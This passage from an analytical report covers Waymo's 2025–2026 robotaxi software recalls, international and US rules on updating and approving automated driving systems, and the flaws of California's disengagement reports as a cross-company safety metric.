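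Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quoted a statement in which Waymo said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This strong record came mostly from earlier software and did not show whether the new release would wait for a stopped school bus.

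### Did the school bus fix work?

Violations continued after the update. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented a total of 23 by 23 January 2026, four more than in late November. Those four occurred over roughly six school weeks, a rate of about 0.7 a week, which is less than half the earlier average. At the earlier rate, about nine would have been expected, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been around 5%, so the update probably helped.

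At least one of the later violations had a different cause, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. This could have happened even if the November update worked as intended, because the update corrected the car's reasoning about priority vehicles, not the answers of remote staff.

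NHTSA opened its recall query into Waymo's fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents remains confidential and that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

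NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply could both be true. Most of the incidents after the fix may have happened before March. Also, most of all the incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate dropped, because the defective software was in wide use for only about nine weeks. For example, if there were 18 incidents in those nine weeks and 22 in the next 30 school weeks, 55% would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have fallen by almost two-thirds.

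Waymo's claim is fairly good evidence that its cars improved. Citations had averaged about 1.6 a week, so about 20 school weeks without any would be very unlikely at that rate, provided that police and schools were still looking as hard. But violations can go uncited, because somebody has to record them and act on them. Waymo has also changed its software since the November 2025 fix, so the improvement may not be due to that fix.

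### Flooded roads and freeway construction

Waymo responded to its next problem by restricting where its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. That day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo excluded more places and weather conditions where its cars might encounter flooding on higher-speed roads. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA required an amended report describing it. A restriction like this preserves more of the old evidence than an update does, because the cars run the same software on roads they have already driven.

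The freeway problem returned after a restriction and again after a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the first part of the history:

1. On 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix.
2. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its awareness of closures and its response to them.
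3. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.
4. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating its software on 16 June.
5. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

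The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said it had identified "an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while working on it.

Because of that restriction, Waymo could do little driverless freeway driving with the new software before service resumed. It would have had to rely mostly on simulation, track tests or cars with safety drivers. The recall covered systems in use since March 2022, so the problem, unlike the school bus defect, was not confined to one recent release, and engineers could not look only at their latest changes.

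### The two recalls of November 2026

Rivers (2026) reports eight further incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, published on 30 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

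Waymo filed both recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the closed-lane incidents arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. It also repeated that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce injury crashes.

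The June update did not fully solve the freeway problem, and it is hard to tell how much it helped. Waymo's June filing describes 13 incidents over 38 days, and the November recall concerns 11 over 40 days, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the first period and had a larger fleet in the second. Comparing incident rates would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period or, better, the number of closures the cars encountered.

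The incidents are also not independent. Seven happened on one day in May and three on one day in November, so several cars may have encountered the same closure, and the effective sample is probably smaller than 13 or 11. Even so, the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and the first of the October incidents illustrate how a fix can appear to have worked until the right conditions recur.

### Do fast updates make fleets safer?

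The strongest argument for fast updates is that a known defect keeps causing failures until someone fixes it. Waymo changed the software in more than 3,000 cars within 18 days of deciding to, without needing owners to visit a workshop. Koopman argues that companies should fix an edge case the first time they see it rather than wait for an embarrassing news story.

Suppose a defect causes two traffic violations a week, and six more weeks of testing would delay the fix. The delay would allow 12 more violations. If releasing the fix without this testing has a 10% chance of introducing an equally serious defect that also lasts six weeks, it would add 1.2 violations on average. Releasing early is therefore better unless the new defect would be more than ten times as harmful as the old one. A defect introduced by a small correction to one rule may well stay within that limit, but this is harder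 to justify assuming for a release that changes how the car predicts all other traffic.

The calculation also assumes that the fix works. Koopman suspects that unwanted behaviour is hard to remove from driving systems built as a single trained network, because engineers must work out which training data will change it. He cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If a fix has a 50% chance of working, the expected benefit of releasing it early is halved. A company that announces success may also stop looking for the remaining causes.

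Developers can often avoid the choice by restricting the ODD while they test. Waymo did this for floods and freeways, but it refused the Austin school district's request to stay off the roads in the mornings and afternoons of school days. That restriction would have reduced service but given Waymo time to check the fix. The case for a rushed update is weaker when a temporary restriction would prevent the same failures.

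A larger fleet would gather evidence faster. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. If each drove 1,000 miles a week, the fleet would cover 76 million miles in under four weeks, and a trial in 5% of it would cover a million miles a week. But a defect that got past the trial would also cause failures ten times as often as in a fleet of 2,000.

AI tools that write code could make the mismatch worse. If they let a developer go from four releases a year to twelve, a fleet driving two million miles a week would collect about 9 million miles per release instead of 26 million. The same tools can also write more regression tests and help with machine-checked proofs, which don't depend on mileage. However, an AI model that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the mistake in both the code and its tests, much as separate teams of programmers make related errors.

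### Rules on software updates

US federal rules do not require Waymo to get NHTSA's approval before updating its cars' software. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and demand a recall if it finds a defect. In the school bus case, it opened an investigation, and Waymo then issued the recall voluntarily. Most of the evidence NHTSA sees therefore comes from failures on the road, while other regulators intervene earlier.

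UN Regulation 156 applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it. It requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates, and an authority reassesses that system at least every three years. For each update, the company must record which vehicles and systems are affected and whether the update changes anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the company must go back to the approval authority. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

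This would make it easier to trace which software a car was running when it failed. It might not have exposed the school bus defect, because a company could correctly record a change to its prediction software without realising how the change would affect buses. The regulation sets no minimum mileage or coverage for an update, and no limit on residual risk.

UN Regulation 185 covers the first approval of automated driving systems. It also makes the manufacturer responsible for managing safety throughout a system's life, including after changes, and for monitoring its performance in service. A developer should therefore ask which claims in its safety case an update affects. For Waymo's August 2025 release, a thorough answer would have covered every feature that used the new predictions.

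**China** restricts over-the-air updates more tightly. Since 2021, its industry ministry has prohibited carmakers from adding or updating automated driving functions this way without approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator told companies to file updates with the authorities, test them adequately and not use them to conceal defects. Requiring approval before release lets an outsider ask for evidence before any passenger is exposed to the new version. It can also delay an urgent fix, and its value depends on whether officials have a better way to judge the new version than the developer does.

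The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the method for developing and testing each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method. Any other significant change needs a new review.

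A robotaxi regulator could apply the same idea to a retrained pedestrian detector. The developer might agree in advance to release it only if it missed no more pedestrians than the old one, overall and separately for children, wheelchair users and people at night. An independent body could check this using test recordings that it kept secret and replaced regularly, so that engineers couldn't tune the detector to them.

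Such a plan works best when a change has predictable effects. A plan for Waymo's new prediction method might have required it to forecast the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians more accurately than the old one. The August release could have passed that test and still driven past school buses, unless someone had thought to test how the car used its forecasts while it waited.

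## What do regulators accept as adequate verification?

Rules on updates are written for systems that somebody has already judged safe enough for the road. In most of the world, a government authority makes that judgement before a vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator intervenes if a defect appears later.

| Regime | Required before service | Who judges it | After release |
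|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Audited safety management, a safety case and tests | Approval authority | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |
| US federal rules | Certification that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Manufacturer | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| California | Permits for testing and for deployment | State agencies | Reports to the state, which can restrict or suspend a permit |
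| European Union | Type approval under a 2022 regulation | National approval authority | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |
| United Kingdom, once its 2024 Act is fully in effect | Type approval and a separate authorisation | Government | Monitoring of vehicles in use |

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, explains that they share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. These countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 treaty that also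 includes the United States, China and Canada, is a template that each country decides whether to put into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that finds it can't do so is expected to tell WP.29 why.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that it would take effect in about a month.

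The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers have to provide several kinds of evidence that it meets this standard.

The first is an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. An auditor might ask who can stop a release, or how near-miss reports reach the engineers. Good answers make a careful search for defects more likely, but they don't show what the search found. Waymo had a safety committee and a process for approving releases, and vehicles running its August 2025 release still drove past school buses.

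The manufacturer also submits a safety case. The approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, and a country that adopts the template can appoint another assessor. The evidence has to combine simulation, track tests and road driving because no single method is enough (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). For emergency braking in rain, a simulator could try thousands of traffic arrangements, a track test could measure the car's actual stopping distance, and road driving could show how often such situations arise.

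UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a proposed amendment to the template, dated two weeks before the vote. The amendment would have manufacturers document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. If the documents stated that engineers had never checked the simulated tyres against real ice, an assessor would know to disregard results on ice. Such documents cover only the limits the developer knows about, but comparing simulated failures with real ones, as Zhao and colleagues propose, can reveal others.

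After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. The vehicles must also carry a data recorder so investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

These rules leave much to judgement. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template did not prescribe a single bright-line performance metric. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

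### How an assessor would decide that testing is sufficient

Regulators are still writing guidance to help assessors apply these rules. The draft explains the requirements and gives examples but adds no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 was due to consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. The proposals behind the draft show how regulators have approached deciding when to stop testing, although some of the wording may have changed since.

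On 30 April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of what makes tests of a car's fall-back response "sufficient". The fall-back response is what the car does when it can't carry on driving normally, such as pulling over. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the proposed text encourages the manufacturer to explain why it chose its test scenarios and to justify their total number. The Commission removed earlier references to the number of users and to statistical methods for assessing sample size.

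Statistical methods could have given the assessor a figure to check. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure to show that the fall-back response works in at least 99% of cases, and about 3,000 to show at least 99.9%. If the rules don't state the required success rate, one company can justify 300 tests and another 3,000, and an assessor has no clear reason to reject either.

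Under the Commission's text, the variety of scenarios depends on the intended use and the ODD. A shuttle that follows one route at 20 km/h shouldn't need the same list of scenarios as a robotaxi that covers a whole city. This is a good argument against a fixed list. It is a weaker argument against a statistical requirement, because the figure of 300 depends on the success rate and the confidence level, not on the size of the ODD, as long as the tests are a random sample of what the vehicle will meet. The practical difficulty is obtaining such a sample, which requires an operational profile.

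SAE International, an engineering standards body, suggested on 27 April that an assessor who notices a situation missing from the manufacturer's evidence should be able to ask for tests of it. The assessor could also ask for variations in starting conditions, parameter ranges or the environment, including at the edge of the ODD or outside it. GlobalAutoRegs adds that the variations would have to be reasonable and within the capabilities of the test tools.

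This power could expose defects that a developer's own tests narrowly missed. DriveFuzz found a bug in Autoware that made the car clip an obstacle only if the obstacle stood within a range of less than a metre. An assessor who asked for tests at half-metre intervals would have exposed the bug, but someone would first have had to think that the obstacle's position mattered.

The authority can also run confirmatory tests. In the Commission's proposed explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority chooses scenarios based on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and may run the tests in simulation. Such tests are much better at checking the developer's evidence than at finding defects the developer missed. Suppose 5% of the results in a safety case are wrong. If the assessor repeats 60 of them at random, there is a 95% chance of including at least one wrong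 result. If the results are all correct but a defect affects one scenario in 10,000, the same 60 tests have a 0.6% chance of finding it. An assessor who starts from the safety case may also overlook the situations it omits, which is a reason to write an independent list of situations first.

According to Inside Global Tech, the scenario analysis is audited to ensure that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. This test is hard to apply to surprises, which by definition the developer did not foresee. An assessor could reasonably expect a developer to foresee a school bus with flashing lights. It is less clear whether anyone should have foreseen that better traffic predictions would cause a waiting car's software to treat the car as being in the bus's way. When developers fail to foresee a problem, regulators applying these rules have to rely on the company's safety management before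 release and on monitoring afterwards.

### How good is a competent and careful driver?

A standard based on human drivers leaves a manufacturer considerable freedom in defining the threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they interpret a "competent and careful" driver and apply the idea in each country. They could model a reference driver, judge the system's behaviour or combine approaches, and the guidance would not favour any approach.

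The choice of model driver can decide whether a crash counts as a failure. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary lorry 55 metres away. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² would stop in about 48 metres. One who brakes equally hard but reacts in 1.5 seconds would need about 63 metres. If the automated car hits the lorry, it has failed by the standard of the faster driver but not by that of the slower one, who could not have avoided the crash either.

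Crash statistics raise a similar problem. Waymo's benchmark implies that average human drivers in its areas have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If careful, sober drivers had half as many, or 1.9, an automated fleet with 2.5 would have fewer injury crashes than average drivers but more than careful ones. The proposed guidance would have manufacturers select and interpret such data appropriately, so the assessor would have to decide whether they had done so.

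Regulation 185's requirements also don't fully match what it tells assessors to check. In a paper of 30 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK listed requirements with no matching assessment provisions, and the reverse. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. Until regulators settle this, two authorities could examine the same requirement in different depth.

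### What regulators plan to add

A new UN working group is due to first meet on 7 December 2026 and deliver draft amendments by January 2029. Its work list includes clearer descriptions of the ODD, thresholds for system updates, and leading metrics, which measure warning signs such as near misses rather than crashes.

The European Commission has tested two possible leading metrics, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time remaining before a collision, on recordings of human driving that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the distance metric ranks the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time and the time metric does so 83.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are promising for detecting dangerous moments, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most of the alarms such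 a metric raised could be false. The results also don't establish that a fleet with fewer alarms will have fewer crashes, particularly when an automated system drives differently from the people in the recordings.

In September, regulators also set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). If one country's investigators learned of an unusual failure, other countries could then ask manufacturers to test for it. This would help with situations that at least one fleet had already encountered.

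The list also includes systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. Japan warned in October that it is hard to see how such a system reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. It has proposed identifying the problems before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements. A safety case for such a system is harder to construct because the developer can no longer argue separately that the car detects a school bus and that it responds to one correctly.

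### The United States

Under US law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA doesn't approve the design before sale. Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026. A developer that fits its system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet the federal standards without showing NHTSA a safety case or any test of how the car drives.

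The federal rulemaking under way in 2026 would not change this. In its March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described three new proposals on lighting, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and the gear selector. They would adapt existing standards, which are based on a human driver and manual controls, to vehicles without manual controls while keeping the same level of safety performance. This matters to companies like Zoox, which builds its own robotaxis and has needed an exemption to run them. *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), from the motor vehicle administrators' association AAMVA, lists the grant of a temporary exemption to Zoox from parts of several standards. None of these measures sets out how thoroughly a developer must look for driving defects.

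NHTSA is doing research that could eventually support such a requirement. It is studying objective ways to choose test scenarios, the use of simulation, and augmented reality tests that mix virtual and physical objects. It is also developing independent trip recorders, which would measure what happened around a vehicle without relying on its own sensors. These could be particularly useful because a developer's logs don't include pedestrians the car's sensors never recorded.

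For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters, including ones on safety management, safety cases, and verification and validation. The topics resemble those of the UN rules. The comment period runs for a year and may be extended.

Federal oversight therefore happens mainly after release. Operators must report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects and demand a recall. This lets regulators judge how the cars behave on the road instead of how well a company argues, and it lets developers correct a fault without waiting for permission. But a new company would need to drive 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its cars were better than human drivers, which would take almost three years with 100 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week. Until then, NHTSA would rely largely on individual incidents.

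States can ask for more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying vehicles to the public, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. Officials can therefore refuse permission at several stages, and they can withdraw it later. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been knocked into its path. A permit system depends on what developers disclose, and the DMV said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

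In 2025 the DMV proposed adding minimum test mileages and a safety case to its requirements. A minimum mileage is easy to check and applies equally to every company, but any distance a start-up could afford would prove little about serious crashes. For example, by the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would be compatible with a rate as high as one every 17,000 miles, about 16 times the rate in Waymo's human benchmark. The requirement could still be worthwhile for screening out immature systems and making developers gain some experience of local roads.

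### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU already approves automated vehicles under its own rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets procedures and technical specifications for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon.

Europe's experience suggests that a flexible rule needs considerable interpretation. Regulators from different member states had to apply the 2022 regulation in the same way, so the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024). An addendum in early 2025 covered safety management and remote operation. A second addendum (JRC, 2025) covers the ODD and the tests that the approval authority itself should carry out. This second addendum came about three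 years after the regulation, and assessors may need a similar period before they apply the new UN rules consistently.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds national requirements to the technical approval. A vehicle must be authorised as self-driving, and the company behind it remains responsible for how it drives. The Act bases its safety principles on "careful and competent" human drivers, which is close to the UN wording. Gardner expects the UN rules to play a central part in Britain's technical requirements. He adds that the government still has to write secondary legislation and guidance on approval, authorisation, operator licences and monitoring, so developers do not yet know in detail what evidence would be enough.

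China appears to be taking a more prescriptive approach. Its representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the UN template "with additional and more detailed provisions", according to the minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. Detailed provisions could make compliance easier to judge. They would also give developers a clearer target to optimise for, and meeting that target wouldn't necessarily mean finding more defects.

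### Aircraft and industrial machinery

Aviation regulators have long set measurable targets for testing conventional software, such as the coverage levels in DO-178C, but meeting those targets shows little about how a trained network will behave. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an alternative called learning assurance, which shifts much of the attention from code to data. A developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the training and test data represent those conditions, and checks how well the network performs on data not used in training. EASA has begun with systems that assist people or work alongside them, and has left more autonomous ones for later.

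If the plan for a runway-detection network lists night landings in rain and the data contain none, an assessor can point to that gap before anyone flies with the system. But even 3,000 representative test images without an error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the network fails on fewer than one image in 1,000. That is far from aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For a critical function, designers would also need independent safeguards, such as a conventional navigation system that overrules the network when the two disagree.

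Aviation can start with low-risk uses because a pilot is still on board. A driverless car has no such intermediate stage once the safety driver leaves, but its developer can limit it to quiet roads, good weather or low speeds.

The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation both apply to AI in safety components, such as a trained network that stops a factory robot arm when a worker comes too close. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, by Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, describes requirements for quality management, risk management and technical documentation. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products, examines how these are met. Much like the UN driving rules, the requirements emphasise a well-run process and a documented argument, so assessors have the same difficulty judging whether a diligent search for defects was also successful.

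### Flexibility and the developer's stopping rule

Supporters of flexible rules point out that the technology changes faster than regulation. A rule written a few years ago might have required separate tests of object detection and path planning, which would make little sense for a car that uses one model for both. Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, welcomed the UN approach as technology-neutral and independent of any particular use. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), he added that common rules would help prevent the fragmented approaches that had caused confusion and extra work for developers.

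The weaknesses of the available metrics strengthen this case. A developer could meet a target for coverage or for the number of scenarios without searching any better, but may find it harder to satisfy an experienced assessor who can ask awkward questions.

When a regulation sets no threshold, the developer proposes its own stopping rule, and the authority has to find a reason to reject it. The developer has the data, the simulator and perhaps hundreds of engineers who know the system, while an assessor may have a few months and a small team. Commercial pressure also tends to favour stopping. Song and colleagues found that time and budgets already influence when companies end their tests. If companies had to justify the number of scenarios, some could write the justification after the money has run out.

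Mutual recognition adds to the problem. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer needs approval from only one authority to sell in every country that applies the regulation. If five authorities each had an independent 20% chance of accepting a weak safety case, a manufacturer that could apply to all of them in turn would have a 67% chance of approval. Sharing refusals and the reasons would reduce this risk, and the workshops that regulators began in October 2026 to compare their experience of the rules should also help. A common minimum would reduce it further, because an authority couldn't accept less without breaking the rule.

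Some proposals would make regulation more flexible. In October the Netherlands suggested regulating AI in vehicles through how companies manage data, models and changes, which would avoid product-specific test procedures. Authorities would not have to reapprove each updated model, but they would rely more on the company's own judgement of which changes matter.

A regulator could let each developer choose its scenarios and tools, but require it to state, for every important claim, a maximum failure rate, a confidence level and the population from which the tests came. A shuttle company and a robotaxi company would then run very different tests of the fall-back response, though both would have to show that it works at least 99% of the time. This approach would work for many routine functions, but not for the rarest failures, which would require an impractical number of tests, or for claims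 such as the completeness of a list of hazards. The Commission could have taken this approach in the guidance on fall-back tests by keeping the references to statistical methods and setting a required success rate.

The UN rules are still a considerable improvement on having no common requirement, because an authority can refuse a weak safety case before the public rides in the car. The International Automobile Federation (FIA), which represents motoring organisations, supports the rules but described them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology. Approval will mean that an authority found the developer's argument convincing, though buyers and passengers may well assume that every approved system has passed the same test.

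## Could one standard metric be compared across developers?

Passengers comparing approved systems would find a single number much easier to use than a safety case. For years, California published the data for such a number in its disengagement reports. These reports are the best available evidence of what happens to a common metric once companies, journalists and investors start to care about it.

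### What California counted

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their autonomous miles and number of "disengagements" each year. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* quotes the legal definition of a disengagement, which covered the autonomous mode ending because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Most people quoted the number of miles per disengagement. That figure left out simulation, private tracks, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit.

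Companies decided for themselves whether a takeover had been necessary for "safe operation". In November 2017, a witness said that one of Cruise's cars had run a red light in San Francisco. Cruise told Jalopnik that the light had turned red while the car was on the crossing, and that the driver had taken over to avoid blocking it. The company did not report the takeover as a disengagement because, in its view, there had been no immediate danger and no system failure.

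A year earlier, Cruise had reported six "qualifying" disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles, or one every 380 miles. But someone involved in the testing said that four or five safety-related disengagements in several dozen miles were normal, or roughly one every ten miles. Nvidia counted disengagements at the start or end of a drive, but Nissan did not. Tesla's only autonomous drive in California in 2019 was 12 miles long and had no disengagements, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of one every four miles.

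### How the reports became a ranking

The press used the reports to rank developers. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) listed 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 12,221 for Cruise, about 1,700 for Zoox and 118 for Apple. A year later, The Robot Report called Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse", with 29,945 and 28,520 miles per disengagement.

Waymo's lead would have meant very little even if both companies had counted disengagements in the same way. Its 2019 figure came from roughly 110 disengagements and Cruise's from 68. With so few events, two companies with identical underlying rates would show a gap at least as large as Waymo's lead more than half the time. Cruise's figure rose from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*,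 Cruise attributed the rise to both upgrades and revamped testing procedures, so an outsider couldn't tell how much the car had improved.

The companies at the top of the table were among the metric's critics. Waymo said the metric did not distinguish its performance from that of others. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he also argued that the reports pushed companies to test in easier places. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, worried that test drivers would feel pressure over whether to engage the system at all.

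Outsiders mostly agreed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. He said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there, and look even better by driving easy freeway miles in the state and doing his real testing elsewhere. The DMV said it did not intend the reports for comparing companies. But Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, found some of the industry's objections disingenuous, because companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

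The reports were still the only standardised measure available to the American public, and the large gap between Waymo's and Apple's figures was probably due in part to real differences in the cars. But if the account of Cruise's 2016 testing was accurate, the choice of definition alone could change a company's figure by a factor of almost 40.

### What California requires now

In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that end disengagement reporting. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since drivers often took over for routine reasons. Companies had 120 days from the date the rules took effect to start reporting the following instead:

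| Report | What companies must count |
|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver because a malfunction or degraded performance prevented the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that stop in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and need someone to retrieve or drive them |
| Hard braking | Slowing by at least 3 m/s, with braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
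| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode |

A template fixes the fields and units of each report. Companies must also send the state their crash reports in the federal format, whatever permit they hold. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that the mileage requirement covers both testing and deployment. If the state publishes both the mileage and crash data, outsiders will be able to calculate each company's crash rate in California, which they can't do from federal crash reports alone.

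The braking rule leaves little room for interpretation because a computer can apply it to any car's recorded speed, but it is less clear what the count means. The DMV changed an earlier threshold because it might have made companies report harmless manoeuvres in which the car responded well. Even with the new threshold, braking hard for a child adds to a company's total, so a car that never notices the child would leave the total lower.

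What counts as a system failure still depends on the company's judgement. Pickle's stop on the crossing might well go unreported again, since Cruise said nothing had failed. The new count could also miss many surprises. If a car stops for a stop sign printed on a T-shirt and the driver takes over, the company could argue that every component worked as designed. The rule should give the state better data about unreliable equipment, but perhaps worse data about situations the developer didn't foresee.

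### What a standard metric would need

RAND researchers concluded that methods of measuring safety must be valid, feasible, reliable and non-manipulatable, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018). A metric for comparing how thoroughly developers search for defects would need a shared definition of what to count, a shared denominator, an adjustment for different operational design domains (ODDs) and weights for severity. It would also have to resist manipulation, and outsiders would have to be able to check the result.

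How developers rank can depend on whether surprises are counted per mile or per hour. Suppose one fleet averages 60 mph on freeways and encounters a surprise every 1,000 miles, while another averages 15 mph in a city and encounters one every 500 miles. The city fleet has twice as many surprises per mile but half as many per hour.

Adjusting for the ODD matters even when companies use the same denominator. In this invented example, company B has half of company A's rate of surprises on both kinds of road, but looks worse overall because it does most of its driving in the city:

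| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 8 surprises in 800,000 miles | 1 in 200,000 miles |
| City | 40 in 200,000 miles | 80 in 800,000 miles |
| Total | 48 in a million miles | 81 in a million miles |
| Adjusted to equal freeway and city mileage | 105 per million miles | About 53 per million miles |

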